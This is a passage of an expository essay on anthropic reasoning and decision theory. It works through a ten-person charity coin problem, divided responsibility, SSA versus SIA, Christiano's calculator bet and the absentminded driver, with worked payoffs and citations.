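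But she cannot use self-confirmation to choose her answer. If the ten people reason alike, "we will all give the same answer" is true whether they all say "yea" or all say "nay". Armstrong builds a decision theory around such linkings, using prior probabilities instead of updated ones. He leaves it incomplete, because agents who differ also need an agreed way to divide what they gain by cooperating.

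### What linkage does to Ruth's sum

Ruth's calculation can now allow for the possibility that the others won't match her. This matters only if the coin landed tails, when a single dissenter reduces the donation to nothing. Let P be the probability that all eight say "yea" if she does, and let Q be the probability that all eight say "nay" if she does, assuming in both cases that the coin landed tails. With her 90% for tails, the expected donations in dollars are:

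- "Yea": 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × P × 1,000 = 10 + 900P
- "Nay": 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × Q × 700 = 70 + 630Q

If the others are certain to match her, P and Q are both 1, which gives the $910 and $700 that she started with.

Causal and evidential choosers can both use these formulas, but they fill in P and Q differently. For an evidential chooser, P is the probability of eight yeas given that Ruth says "yea", and Q is the probability of eight nays given that she says "nay". Both can be 1, because they rest on different suppositions about what she does. For a causal chooser, P and Q are the probabilities that the others will all say "yea" and that they will all say "nay", whatever Ruth does, so they can't add up to more than 1. More than one forecast of the others' answers can be consistent with everybody choosing well, so the causal chooser's problem is a question about equilibria.

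Suppose Ruth reasons evidentially and thinks each of the eight other deciders has a 90% chance of matching her, independently of the others. The chance that all eight match her is then only 0.9⁸, or about 43%, which makes "yea" worth about $397 and "nay" about $341. The table gives the results for other strengths of linkage, including 50%, the rate she should expect from strangers who answer by tossing coins.

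| Chance that each decider matches Ruth | Chance that all eight match | "Yea" | "Nay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | $14 | $72 |
| 80% | 17% | $161 | $176 |
| 90% | 43% | $397 | $341 |
| 95% | 66% | $607 | $488 |
| 99% | 92% | $840 | $651 |
| 100% | 100% | $910 | $700 |

The ranking changes where 10 + 900P equals 70 + 630Q. If P and Q are equal, this happens when both are 2/9, which requires each of the eight people to match Ruth with probability of about 0.83. (The twins' break-even point is close to this only by coincidence.) "Yea" is better above 0.83, and "nay" is better below it, since complete agreement is then unlikely on tails and "nay" does much better on heads.

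The table assumes that the other deciders depart from Ruth's answer independently, and the results are quite different if they tend to depart together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all eight think exactly as she does and a 20% chance that all eight are tossing coins. Each of them still matches her 90% of the time, but the chance that all eight match is now about 80%, almost twice as high as before, and the values rise to $731 for "yea" and $574 for "nay". So Ruth can't work out P from how often one other person would agree with her. She has to consider whether the causes of disagreement are private to each person, such as a slip in arithmetic, or affect everyone at once, such as confusing instructions.

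P and Q can also differ. If the group agreed on "nay" at the meeting, the others are more likely to match a decider who keeps to the agreement than one who breaks it. In general, "yea" is better only if P is greater than about 0.07 + 0.7Q. Suppose each of the others has a 95% chance of matching a "yea" from Ruth and a 99% chance of matching a "nay". From the table, "yea" is worth $607 and "nay" $651, so she should say "nay" even though either answer would probably be unanimous.

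These figures show how linkage changes the result of Ruth's calculation, but not that her calculation is the right one to use. If she put 50% for tails into the same formulas instead of 90%, "yea" would be worth 50 + 500P and "nay" 350 + 350Q. As long as P and Q are equal, "nay" is then worth at least $150 more, however strong the linkage is. Strong linkage therefore favours "yea" only in combination with the 90%, and Ruth has not yet shown that she may combine them. The top rows of the table don't justify what the group agreed at the meeting either. At 80% linkage the calculation favours "nay", but with an expected donation of $176, whereas a group that reliably kept to "nay" would raise $700 every time.

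### The voter's illusion

Ruth's estimate of P and Q also depends on whether ordinary people treat their own choices as linked to other people's. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested this with 315 undergraduates and an imaginary election. An anonymous student summary, Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, describes the design. The students imagined supporting Party A in a two-party country. Each party had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters were independents. Some students read that supporters of the two parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout among its own supporters would win.

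A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but Quattrone and Tversky found that more students said they would vote when the result depended on the turnout of party supporters. Under that theory, a student's decision to vote is a sign that other supporters of Party A will vote too, and so that the party will win. Under the other theory, the decision may still be a sign that they will vote, but it doesn't indicate who will win, because the other party's supporters will turn out at the same rate. According to Wikisum, students who read the turnout theory were also more likely to think their decision would affect whether other supporters voted.

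That last belief is the "voter's illusion", and it is a mistake about cause and effect, since a private decision to vote doesn't cause anyone else to vote. But the greater willingness to vote need not be a mistake, because an evidential chooser who knew that the decision would influence nobody could also have more reason to vote under the turnout theory. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, as both predict the same difference between the groups. It also measured only what students said they would do in an invented election, and a writer on Wikisum doubts that people would behave the same way in a real one. It didn't measure how closely the decisions of like-minded voters agree, which someone in Ruth's position would need to know.

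Choosing an act because it is a sign of something good is much harder to defend in Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Some learned that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others learned that such people tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had learned was healthy. But if someone keeps an arm in the water in order to look healthy, the result reflects their wishes and is weak evidence about their heart.

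Voting deliberately doesn't spoil the evidence in the same way, as long as other supporters share the voter's reasons for going to the polls. Similarly, Ruth's "yea" is good evidence about the other deciders if it comes from an argument they are also likely to find and accept. If she says it on a whim, or only because a unanimous "yea" would be pleasant news, she has little reason to expect the other eight to say it too.

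## Matching the probability to the payoff

Suppose Ruth can be certain that every other decider will answer as she does. She is also right to put 90% on tails. She still calculates $910 for "yea" and $700 for "nay", while the group calculated $550 and $700 at the meeting. If her probability and her prediction are both sound, the mistake must be in how she combines them with the payoffs.

### How the number of deciders enters the sum

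Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let n(w) be the number of deciders in it. Let U(w) be the joint payoff, meaning the whole result in that world if all the deciders follow a given policy. At the meeting, the group values a policy like this:

- Ex ante value = the sum over all worlds of P(w) × U(w)

Ruth's chance of becoming a decider in world w was n(w)/10. By Bayes' rule, her posterior for w is therefore proportional to P(w) × n(w). To make her probabilities add up to 1, she divides by the expected number of deciders, E, which here is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. If she then multiplies by the joint payoff, she gets:

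- Ruth's value = the sum over all worlds of P(w) × n(w) × U(w), divided by E

Dividing by E shrinks the value of every policy in the same proportion, so it can't change which policy is best, but the extra n(w) can. It gives tails nine times as much weight as heads, although the coin is fair and the charity gets only one donation per run. Ruth could cancel it by crediting herself with an equal share of the joint payoff, U(w)/n(w).

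She can thus use either the prior or the posterior, and credit herself with either the whole result or a share of it. The last column of the table shows how large the donation for a unanimous "yea" on tails must be for each method to favour "yea", with the other payments unchanged.

| Probability and payoff | Weight on U(w) | "Yea" | "Nay" | Favours "yea" above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, whole result | P(w) | $550 | $700 | $1,300 |
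| Posterior, share | P(w) / E | $110 | $140 | $1,300 |
| Posterior, whole result | P(w) × n(w) / E | $910 | $700 | $767 |
| Prior, share | P(w) / n(w) | $106 | $389 | $6,100 |

The prior with the whole result and the posterior with a share always rank policies in the same order. The posterior with the whole result double counts, because it weights a world's probability by its number of deciders and then counts the group's whole result for each decider. The prior with a share makes the opposite mistake and gives too little weight to worlds with many deciders. It happens to favour "nay" here, but it would still do so if a unanimous "yea" on tails raised $5,000, even though "yea" would then have an ex ante value of $2,550.

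Adding up the deciders' claims over 1,000 runs shows the double counting. If everyone always says "yea", the charity receives about $550,000. Those runs contain 5,000 deciders, and if each takes credit for the whole donation, an average of $910, they claim $4.55 million in total. The claims add up to $550,000 if each decider takes credit only for a share of the donation, an average of $110.

The $910 is still an accurate forecast of the donation in runs where Ruth is a decider. But the others also say "yea" in runs where she isn't one. A reader of *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a LessWrong post that posed the ten-person problem as a challenge, attributed the error to leaving those runs out.

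Another reader explained how the group can do badly when nearly everyone is right about the coin. Once the organiser has told people their roles, nine of the ten can guess the coin correctly, and one will be wrong. On tails, the person who is wrong is the one who isn't a decider, so the mistake does no harm. On heads, that person is the only decider. Individuals are therefore right 90% of the time, but a group that acts on its deciders' guesses is right only half the time. A third reader suggested treating the deciders as a collective, whose probability for tails stays at 50%, and using that probability for results the collective produces.

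### Divided responsibility

Using the posterior with a share of the result is known as *divided responsibility*. In the ten-person problem, Ruth divides the tails donation by nine and leaves the heads donation whole:

- "Yea": 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110
- "Nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

These are in the same ratio as $550 and $700. A commenter on *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* described a version in which the organiser actually splits the money among the deciders, who pass it on to the charity. Before the toss, each of the ten expects to handle $55 if the deciders say "yea" and $70 if they say "nay". Ruth had an even chance of handling nothing, so learning that she is a decider doubles both figures, and the figure for "nay" is still larger.

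The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea to Yudkowsky, in conversation, as an answer to the green-room puzzle. Yudkowsky had at first suspected double counting there, because the number of copies who gain a dollar varies with the coin. He then found that the conflict survives when the payoff has nothing to do with the number of copies. In this version the copies care only about how many paperclips exist. If all the copies in green rooms say yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they disagree, the experimenter destroys five. Saying yes has these values:

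- After waking in a green room: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips
- Before the experiment: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip

Bostrom's suggestion was that each copy should consider itself 1/18 responsible for the paperclip gained on heads, when eighteen copies decide, and 1/2 responsible for the three lost on tails, when two do:

- With shares: 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips

The answer is now no at both times. The value is a tenth of the ex ante figure because the expected number of copies in green rooms is ten. This version also shows that double counting occurs if each decider treats the whole result as their own, even if nobody multiplies the payoff by the number of deciders.

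Yudkowsky's first reaction to the suggestion was distaste, and it is reasonable to ask whether a share of the donation describes anything real or only makes the arithmetic work. If nine deciders say "yea" on tails, the charity gets $1,000. If Ruth alone had said "nay", it would have got nothing, so her answer made a difference of $1,000, not $111. The same is true of the other eight, so the differences add up to $9,000. This causal reasoning gives no basis for crediting Ruth with a ninth of the donation.

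Splitting the credit equally is also a choice. If Ruth took all the credit whenever she was a decider, and the others took credit only when she was not, the credit for each donation would still add up to 100%, but her calculation would again give $910 against $700. A critic of divided responsibility objected that decision theory is about achieving your goals, not dividing up credit or blame. The critic added that anyone who can rescale the payoff in each world as they like can justify almost any choice with any set of probabilities.

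Armstrong defended the idea with a case in which ten people must vote unanimously to pass a policy that benefits them all. Suppose the rule changes so that each yes vote brings about a tenth of the policy. If the ten are sure to vote alike, the outcome is the same under both rules, and each vote clearly contributes a tenth under the new one. It is hard to see why the voters should value their votes differently under the old rule.

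This argument holds only to the extent that the voters are certain to agree. If one voter dissents, the group loses a tenth of the policy under the new rule and all of it under the old one. Shares are therefore best understood as a way to divide the result of a joint decision so that the deciders' separate calculations add up to the group's total. They don't measure what one decider could change by acting alone.

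### Can behaviour reveal the probability?

Armstrong used divided responsibility to argue more generally that people can hold different anthropic probabilities and still always make the same decisions. Suppose Beauty's charity gains $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads if she says yes every time she wakes. A thirder who takes half the responsibility on tails values saying yes at 2/3 × $4/2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents. A halfer who takes full responsibility values it at 1/2 × $4 − 1/2 × $3, or 50 cents. In bets of this kind, the thirder's figure is always two-thirds of the halfer's, so they accept the same bets.

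Armstrong states a related result, that someone who uses evidential decision theory and SSA generally acts like someone who uses causal decision theory and SIA. He cites an earlier technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Anthropics* (2012), for the role of responsibility. He concludes that you can't work out someone's anthropic probabilities from their actions unless you also know how they choose.

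The ten-person problem is a counterexample unless one restricts the claim. If Ruth uses SSA and regards herself as a random draw from all ten people, she gets 90% for tails, as she would with SIA. Taking full responsibility then leads her to "yea", while SIA with shares leads her to "nay". The two methods agree only if she limits her reference class to the deciders.

The same critic devised a harder case, where it is less obvious who belongs in the reference class. An experimenter tosses two fair coins. If both land heads, the experimenter creates three copies of a person, one in each of Rooms 1, 2 and 3. Each of the other three results produces only one copy, in a different room for each result. Every copy sees a sign that truthfully rules out one of the rooms it isn't in, chosen at random. Each copy then picks a coupon, and a charity gets the money only if all the copies pick the same one.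 Coupon A pays $12 if both coins landed heads and nothing otherwise. Coupon B pays $6 if both landed heads and $2.40 otherwise. Before the experiment, the expected payout is $3 for A and $3.30 for B.

Now a copy reads "This is not Room 2". What each method recommends depends on its probability for two heads:

| Method | Probability of two heads | Coupon A | Coupon B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, responsibility divided by three | 1/2 | $2.00 | $2.20 |
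| SSA, leaving out any copy in Room 2 | 1/3 | $4.00 | $3.60 |
| SSA, counting every copy | 1/4 | $3.00 | $3.30 |

The critic used the middle row to argue that SSA with full responsibility leads to the wrong coupon. Armstrong replied with the bottom row. The critic then pointed out that SSA's answer depends on which copies one counts, and that three copies who read different signs are still making one joint decision. Armstrong accepted that the equivalence needs a suitable reference class. With that condition, the equivalence is true but less surprising, because the divisor for responsibility is then just the ratio between the SIA and SSA weights. It still supports his more modest point that betting behaviour alone cannot settle the dispute between halfers and thirders.

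### If each decider has a separate bet

A small change in the rules makes Ruth's original calculation correct. Suppose the organiser makes a separate donation for each decider's answer. A "yea" now brings in $1,000 on tails or $100 on heads, a "nay" brings in $700, and nobody loses anything if the deciders disagree. Ruth expects her own answer to raise:

- "Yea": 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910
- "Nay": $700

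At the meeting, before she knows whether she will be a decider, the corresponding figures are:

- "Yea": 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $455
- "Nay": 0.5 × $700 = $350

"Yea" is better at both times, and for the ten people together it is worth $4,550, against $3,500 for "nay". There are nine donations on tails and one on heads, so tails should get nine times the weight, and the posterior gives it that weight. The joint payoff for "yea" on tails is now $9,000, and Ruth's $1,000 share of it now equals the amount her answer causes to be donated.

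Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* ("de se" means self-locating), proved a general result of this kind for Sleeping Beauty. He calls a game *additive* if Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and each action adds its own amount to the total payoff, whatever she does at other awakenings. In every additive game, a thirder who reasons causally gets the highest possible ex ante payoff.

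The proof compares Beauty's ex ante payoff with a thirder's expected earnings from the present awakening. Beauty has to follow the same policy at every awakening where she would have the same information. Each of these awakenings contributes to her ex ante payoff the prior probability of its world multiplied by what her action earns there. A thirder's probability of being at that awakening is the same prior probability divided by a constant, so a thirder who maximises her expected earnings from the present awakening also maximises the ex ante sum. The original ten-person problem isn't additive, because what Ruth's "yea" adds on tails depends on what the other eight say.

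An example that Conitzer credits to an anonymous reviewer shows how an evidential chooser can go wrong even with separate payments. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between Left, which pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails.

| Method | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1/2 × $5 = $2.50 | 1/2 × 2 × $2 = $2.00 |
| Thirder, counting this awakening's payment | 1/3 × $5 = $1.67 | 2/3 × $2 = $1.33 |
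| Thirder, counting all payments | 1/3 × $5 = $1.67 | 2/3 × 2 × $2 = $2.67 |

Left is better ex ante, and the thirder who counts only the present payment chooses it. The evidential thirder reasons that if she chooses Right at one tails awakening, she chooses it at both, so she counts both payments. Conitzer points out that she then counts the number of tails awakenings twice, once in the 2/3 and once in the doubled payment.

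A halfer who reasons causally can make the opposite mistake. If Left pays $3 on heads instead of $5, the halfer expects $1.50 from Left and $1 from Right at the current awakening, so she chooses Left. But the ex ante value of choosing Right every time is $2, while that of choosing Left is $1.50. The halfer gives tails too little weight because she multiplies its prior probability by a single payment, although on tails she gets paid twice.

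The pairings that Tewolde and colleagues define avoid both of these mistakes in Beauty's case. With thirding, the probability already reflects the number of awakenings, so their formula changes her action at one decision point and keeps the rest of her strategy fixed. With double halving, the probability doesn't reflect that number, and evidential reasoning includes it in the payoff instead. The second pairing doesn't solve Ruth's problem, because double halving also gives her 90% for tails. If she uses 50% in her calculation, her reason can't be that she thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

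The right payoff also depends on what the person values. Beauty should pay up to about 67p for Armstrong's £1 tails coupon if the profits from all her awakenings go to one cause. Armstrong also considers a Beauty who treats each awakening as a separate person and wants to maximise their average profit. At a price of *x* pounds, the average is 1 − *x* on tails and −*x* on heads, so she should pay only up to 50p. If she includes other people in the average, she should pay more, up to about 64p with eight others. These prices all come from the prior probabilities, so a thirder and a halfer with the same values can agree on them.

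### If one decider's answer counts

Suppose instead that the organiser makes a single donation but does not require the deciders to agree. On tails, the organiser picks one of the nine deciders at random and uses that person's answer. On heads, the organiser uses the only decider's answer. Ruth learns that she is a decider, but not whether her answer will be used.

She should still be 90% confident of tails. But her answer has only a 1 in 9 chance of counting on tails, and it is certain to count on heads. If she supposes that it does count, the odds change as follows:

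- Odds of tails to heads, given that Ruth's answer counts: (9 × 1/9) to (1 × 1), or 1 to 1

On that supposition, "yea" is worth $550 and "nay" $700, as at the meeting. She can suppose this because her choice has no effect otherwise. Voting theorists reason similarly about a pivotal voter, one whose vote changes the result.

She can reach the same conclusion without supposing anything. There is a 10% chance that the coin landed tails and her answer counts, a 10% chance that it landed heads and her answer counts, and an 80% chance that it landed tails and someone else's answer counts. What her own answer adds is therefore:

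- "Yea": 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $110
- "Nay": 0.1 × $700 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

Dividing responsibility gave the same figures in the original problem. Here Ruth's ninth is the probability that her answer will decide a $1,000 donation, and no one has to work out how to divide the credit. She doesn't need to know how the others will answer, because their answers can't affect the value of hers, so "nay" is right even if they are strangers who toss coins to choose.

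As long as the deciders all agree, the charity gets the same amount under this rule as under the original one. That gives some support to using shares in the original problem. But if Ruth decides differently from the others on tails, she would reduce the donation to nothing under the original rule and would probably have no effect under this one. Someone who reasons causally has to take that difference into account.

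### The calculator bet

In each of these examples, the coin determines how many people get to decide. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, showed that the same mistake can arise when the number of people is fixed. Suppose you think a mathematical statement, X, is 50% likely to be true. You check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and it shows "true". You should now be 99% confident in X, and it seems obvious that you should bet on X at that probability.

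But suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of you, each with its own calculator and the chance to make the same bet on seeing "true". You care about the total that all the copies win. The bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, so ordinarily you would want to be more than 99.9% confident before accepting. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and can bet. If it is false, only 0.01N do. An evidential chooser who has updated on the display values the bet at:

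- 0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about +$0.88N

The chooser accepts, and would continue to accept until the possible loss reached $9,801, which amounts to betting with about 99.99% confidence. Before anyone uses a calculator, the policy of accepting this bet on seeing "true" has a very different value:

- 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about −$4.51N

There are N copies whether X is true or false, but n(w) in the general formula has to be the number who see "true" and face this bet. That number is 99 times as large if X is true. The updated probability already reflects this difference, so adding up the winnings of all those copies counts it twice.

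You can correct this by keeping the 99% probability and counting only your own bet, which has an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. Or you can add up all the copies' winnings but use the prior probability. With either method, you would reject the bet, but you would accept it if the possible loss were less than $99.

Christiano prefers to drop the update. He argues that if you care about all your copies and your choice is evidence about theirs, evidential decision theory requires you to add up their results. Updating then describes what happens within the expected value calculation, rather than a step before it. But the arithmetic doesn't require dropping the update, since a person who cares about every copy can still be 99% confident in X as long as they don't weight the copies' total winnings by that 99%.

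One reader defended the original calculation by arguing that the extra weight is a real effect of the choice, since many more copies accept the bet along with you when X is true. The reader compared this with a case in which all N copies bet whenever you do, each backing whatever its own calculator displays. Then 99% of them win $1 and 1% lose $1,000 whether X is true or false, for a total loss of $9.01N, so you should refuse. In the original bet, when X is true, the copies whose calculators display "false" avoid a loss by not betting, and the reader considered this a real improvement.

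More copies bet when X is true, as the reader says, so a correct calculation has to weight by the number of copies, but only once. The ex ante calculation already does this and still gives a loss. Suppose there are 100 copies and 1,000 statements, half of them true, and the calculators are wrong exactly 1% of the time. For each of the 500 true statements, 99 copies win $1, which makes $49,500 in total. For each of the 500 false ones, one copy bets and loses $1,000, which makes $500,000. Counting every copy that bets, the net loss is $450,500.

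Double counting can even make it seem worthwhile to create copies. Suppose you have $10 for a charity and could spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning the charity $100. If the ticket wins, you will make 1,000 copies of yourself in exactly your present state of mind, so that none of you can tell whether the draw has happened. Under SIA, winning has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 and losing has a weight of 0.99 × 1. If you adopt the plan, you should then be 91% confident that the ticket wins, which makes the plan seem worth $91 to the charity. But it will raise only $1 on average, which is less than the $10 you could have donated directly.

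Dividing the prize by 1,001 leads to the right choice here, but it gives the plan a value of about 9 cents instead of $1. The plan raises the expected number of copies from 1 to 11, so E is no longer the same for both options. So if a choice can change the number of deciders, the posterior with shares may rank the options differently from the ex ante calculation.

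## Updating while holding the other decisions fixed

A causal decision theorist keeps both the 90% and the full payments, rather than counting only Ruth's ninth of the donation. Ruth forecasts what the other deciders will say, treats the forecast as fixed, and works out what her own "yea" or "nay" would achieve. A policy is an *equilibrium* if, when everyone follows it, no decider could do better by departing from it alone.

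The formulas for her two answers are the same as before, 10 + 900P for "yea" and 70 + 630Q for "nay". P is now her fixed probability that the other eight deciders on tails will all say "yea", and Q is her fixed probability that they will all say "nay".

### Three equilibria in the ten-person problem

Suppose Ruth expects the others to say "nay". Her own "nay" is then worth $700. A lone "yea" would raise $100 on heads and nothing on tails, so given her 90% confidence in tails, it is worth $10. She should say "nay", and so should any other decider with the same forecast. She doesn't have to give up that confidence, which counts against a lone "yea" because a single dissenter ruins the donation on tails.

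If Ruth expects the others to say "yea", her "yea" is worth $910 on average and a lone "nay" is worth $70, all of it from the case where the coin lands heads. So she should say "yea". If people can randomise, there is a third equilibrium, in which each person says "yea" with a probability of about 0.71. Both of Ruth's answers are then worth about $70, so she has no reason to depart from that rate.

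| Everyone's chance of saying "yea" | Ruth's "yea" | Ruth's "nay" | Ex ante value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $700 | $700 |
| About 0.71 | $70 | $70 | $160 |
| 1 | $910 | $70 | $550 |

In her original argument, Ruth compared $910 with $700, but no single decider chooses between those amounts. If the others say "yea", she chooses between $910 and $70, and if they say "nay", between $10 and $700. The argument for abandoning the plan therefore depended on both the update and treating a switch by everyone as something she could choose.

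The method doesn't determine which equilibrium she should expect. If the ten people agreed on "nay" at the meeting, the forecast is easy and she keeps to the agreement. Without a meeting, she may be sure that the others have all settled on the same answer but have no idea which. P and Q are then both 1/2, which makes "yea" worth $460 and "nay" $385. If everyone is in that position, they all say "yea" and end up with the worse of the two unanimous policies, even though each chose correctly given the forecast.

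An equilibrium can also be much worse than the best plan. Suppose a unanimous "yea" on tails raised only $70 instead of $1,000. For a decider who expected the rest to say "yea", saying "nay" would still be worth $70, and saying "yea" would be worth $73. The group could therefore keep saying "yea" and raise an average of $85 per round, when the best plan would raise $700.

Dropping the update would not remove the bad equilibrium. A decider who assigns 50% to tails and expects the others to say "yea" still values "yea" at $550 and "nay" at $350. Dropping the update would also cause a new error in the version where the organiser makes a separate donation for each answer, because the decider would compare $550 for "yea" with $700 for "nay" and wrongly say "nay".

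### The absentminded driver

In the ten-person problem the coin decides how many people choose, but in the best-known example of this method the number of choices depends partly on the choices themselves. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

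He can't plan to do different things at the two exits, since he can't tell them apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. Suppose he continues with probability *p* each time. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth:

- Ex ante value: 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

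Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Now he arrives at an exit. Over 300 trips on this plan, he reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so he should put 3/5 on being at the first. This is generalised thirding, which Piccione and Rubinstein call consistency. He then considers changing what he does here, on the assumption that he follows the plan at the other exit:

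- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he gains nothing by changing the plan at this one exit. He may as well randomise as he intended.

The result is different if he thinks he is choosing a rule for this exit and any later one. With his credence fixed at 3/5, the value of switching to a new *p* is:

- New rule: 3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

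This is highest when *p* is 1/3, where it reaches 1.8, so the driver now wants to abandon a plan that he made with the same aims and the same information. But if he continued with probability 1/3 on every trip, his average would fall to 1. His credence would also be out of date, because a driver who continues a third of the time should put 3/4 on being at the first exit. With that credence, he would want to continue half the time. Repeating the revision takes him to 5/12 and eventually to 4/9, which is the best rule given the credence it implies. That rule averages about 1.19, less than he would get by tossing a coin at each exit.

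The driver's mistake is to apply his new rule at a later exit but not at an earlier one. When he supposes that he is at the second exit, he assumes that he passed the first under the old plan, but he would have changed his rule at the first exit for the same reason. He also double counts exits, in the same way that one can double count deciders. The second exit enters his calculation once as a place where he might be now and again as part of the future he controls if he is at the first.

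A reader of Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* tried to repair the calculation by letting the credence vary with *p* from the start. The value of the new rule is then (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about 0.53, still not the ex ante optimum of 2/3. The numerator is exactly twice the ex ante value, since every trip with a nonzero payoff reaches both exits. The denominator is the expected number of exits he reaches. A rule that makes him exit sooner reduces that number, which raises the average without making him any better off.

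The driver can value his prospects differently at an exit and in the bar without harm. If he keeps to his plan, the trip is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern's way of putting the puzzle, in which the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip when he is in the bar but would refuse it as soon as he reached an exit.

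In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry give an example in which such a change of attitude is profitable. A passenger has no control over the route, and the car goes past each of two exits with probability 1/2. At each exit, the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car passes both. At the start, a ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning and is a bad buy. At an exit, the passenger should assign probability 2/3 to its being the first, so the chance of winning is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, and the ticket is a good buy. Buying at every exit makes $5 a trip on average, because the passenger buys a second ticket only if the car has passed the first exit, which raises the chance of winning to 1/2.

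### May the driver treat his other turn as fixed?

Piccione and Rubinstein think the driver should obviously follow the best plan, but they are less sure what this implies about reasoning at the exit. They call a plan time consistent if the driver never wants to replace it with another for the rest of the trip, and only the 4/9 plan passes this test. They also define a "modified multiself" test, in which each occasion for choosing has its own "self", who takes the other selves' behaviour as given. The 2/3 plan passes this second test. They find both tests somewhat intuitive but consider neither universally valid.

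Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage and at the exit differ, but that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver can determine only what he does there, and he knows that he will reason the same way at both exits. He can coordinate his two choices only when planning, so once he is driving, he can only ask whether his present choice is a good response to the other.

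Piccione and Rubinstein object that changing one turn while holding the other fixed is no less mysterious than controlling both at once. If the driver departs from the plan now, they ask, why should he treat that as a single event that tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles on? Evidential decision theorists make the same argument about twins in the prisoner's dilemma, and a causal theorist can give the same answer in both cases. But the objection doesn't rescue the 4/9 rule. Even someone who thinks the driver controls both turns wouldn't want that rule, because it combines this control with a credence that already reflects how many turns there are.

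In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that the problem is set out wrongly, because no single decision point in a model should occur twice on the same route. His alternative has two agents who share the driver's aims. Each is equally likely to face the first exit, and the other faces the second exit if the trip gets that far. If both continue with probability 2/3, a given agent has a 1/2 chance of acting first and a 1/3 chance of acting second. An agent who has to act should therefore assign probability (1/2)/(5/6), or 3/5, to being first. In this version, the driver's credence is as uncontroversial as Ruth's 90%, because either agent might not have had to choose.

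The only equilibrium in which Gilboa's two agents behave alike is the driver's best plan. But the game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues goes first and they get home, so this equilibrium is worth 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver can't achieve it, since he can't tell which agent he is supposed to be. They also doubt that anyone would think about the drive as two independent selves.

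Unlike the driver's own problem, Gilboa's game doesn't require its players to forget anything. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested it in *Absent-Minded Drivers in the Lab*. Such a test measures how two people with a shared payoff choose, so it can't settle what a forgetful person may hold fixed about their own behaviour.

Halpern proposed that the driver should reconsider only at the first exit. He then keeps his plan, because he has not yet passed an exit and the calculation is the same as it was in the bar. One defense is that if he would ever want to change the plan, he would do so at the first exit, so wanting to change it shows that he is there. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that he should then also draw conclusions from *not* wanting to change it, but Halpern's assumption assigns zero probability to his being at the second exit in that case too.

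### Why the best plan is always an equilibrium

The driver's two options came out exactly equal for a general reason. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if a plan is optimal ex ante, someone who follows it and updates by generalised thirding can never gain by changing only the present act. The theorem covers any problem in which one person chooses under imperfect memory and can randomise separately on each occasion.

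The ten-person problem shows why it holds. If everyone starts out saying "nay" and each decider switches to "yea" 1% of the time, there are 0.05 switches per run on average, because a run has five deciders on average. On Ruth's updated figures, a lone switch costs $690, the difference between $700 and $10, so the switches should cost the group about 0.05 × $690 = $34.50 per run. The exact ex ante loss is slightly smaller, at $33.27, because some tails runs contain two or more switches, and these lose no more than runs with one. As switches become rarer, this gap shrinks much faster than the loss itself.

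The same reasoning works in general. Let ε be a small probability of switching to some other act, and let E be the expected number of decisions under the original policy. Then:

- Change in ex ante value ≈ ε × E × (updated gain from changing one act)

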